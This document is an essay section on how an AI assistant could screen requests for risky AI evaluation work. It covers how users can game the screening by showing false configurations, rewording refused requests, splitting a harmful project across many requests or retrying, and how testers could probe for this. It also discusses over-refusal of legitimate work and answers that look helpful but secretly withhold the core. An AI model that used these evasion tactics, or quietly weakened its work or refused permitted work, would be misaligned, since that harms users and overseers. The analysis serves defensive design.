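Because the request leaves the system connected to the internet, the assistant helps only with the safer part. It builds the closed network, installs the tools and prepares the test, but doesn't launch the test while the connection is open. If the evaluator needs the live internet, for example to study how the model behaves on ordinary websites, the assistant refers them to verified access. That test would also need a short list of permitted addresses and a person watching who can stop it.

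If the system is closed from the start, the assistant tries to reach an outside address and gives full help if it can't. If it does reach one, it stops and tells the evaluator.

### Where the procedure could fail

Once the questions are public, people can prepare for them and have a language model write the answers. Some of this preparation is useful, because a user who learns that the assistant will help fully if the network is closed, and then closes it, has made the test safer whatever their motive. The danger is false evidence, such as a user showing the assistant a secure configuration and then running the test with a different one. The assistant can catch this if it launches the test itself, but not if it only gives advice, so it should trust the answers less when someone else will run the dangerous step.

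Users may also reword a request until it gets through. *SIGMA* sensibly treats a new framing as a reason to reconsider a refusal only if it changes the harm. A working attack tool can do the same harm even if the user wants it for a novel, but it may do far less if the machine has been disconnected.

The most serious weakness is that a user can split a harmful project into harmless pieces. If someone divides a project with a 5% risk into 50 requests, each seems to carry a risk of about 0.1%. Linder and colleagues admit that their framework can miss this, and cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers divided up their work. The assistant can assess the whole project only if the pieces appear in one conversation or one set of files. Its maker can search across a customer's conversations, but no single maker can see all the pieces if the user spreads them among several companies' assistants.

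The questions also put a larger burden on small teams and independent researchers. A company has staff who write safety plans, while a student may never have seen one. The assistant can reduce this burden by scaling its demands to the danger, accepting a script or a screenshot in place of a formal document, and never requiring a university address. It can also supply missing safeguards itself, such as by writing a stop condition that a student can have working in ten minutes.

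Inconsistent verdicts are unfair and make the procedure less secure. If an assistant refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, a user who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since even the cybersecurity experts working with Linder and colleagues disagreed about how much skill certain tasks took. OpenAI argues that specific written guidance reduces variation between similar requests, and compares it to the way case law fills gaps in a constitution. A file of close cases, each with one changed fact that reverses the verdict, could do the same for frontier AI work. The assistant's maker could also keep a record of refusals, so that a repeated request gets the same answer unless a fact has changed.

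### Measuring the errors

Asking questions instead of refusing outright lets some dangerous requests through. Suppose step 1 is as accurate as the reviewer in the earlier example, and the later steps stop 80% of the dangerous requests they examine and 10% of the harmless ones.

| Per 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous | Refuse every flagged request | Ask questions, then decide |
|---|---|---|
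| Harmless requests turned away | 1,998 | 200 |
| Dangerous requests stopped | 95 | 76 |
| Dangerous requests that get help | 5 | 24 |

By asking the questions, the assistant helps with about 1,800 more harmless requests and 19 more dangerous ones. The benefit is worth the added risk if the worst result is a wasted training run, but far from worth it if the worst result is a pandemic. This is another reason to apply fixed limits before asking any questions.

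All the percentages behind this table are invented, but a company could measure them. Like Campbell and colleagues, it could collect real requests from work known to be legitimate, such as finished safety research projects, and measure the share the assistant refuses. It should also record whether the users got their work done. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human graders counted an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted. The same rule would expose secretly weakened work.

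To find what share of dangerous requests an assistant helps with, testers would have to write dangerous requests and send them to it. Some should differ from a harmless request by a single fact, as in the four cases above. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) recommends also testing requests that use euphemisms, hide the task in code or spread it over several messages. Testers should record how much usable capability each answer provides, as well as whether the assistant complied, because the same answer can serve both good and bad ends.

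The judgement about what the help adds needs its own experiment, because requests that step 1 lets through skip the later steps. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing three conditions: people working alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. They suggest making the study large enough to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement.

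Testers can check how the assistant weighs answers by changing one thing at a time. Adding a claim of authorisation or improving the prose should barely affect the verdict, while closing the network should affect it a lot. Running the same request repeatedly would show how consistent the verdicts are.

Even good results would leave some doubt about rare failures. If testers sent 300 dangerous requests and the assistant stopped every one, its true miss rate could still be about 1%. Real attackers may also try things the testers didn't think of.
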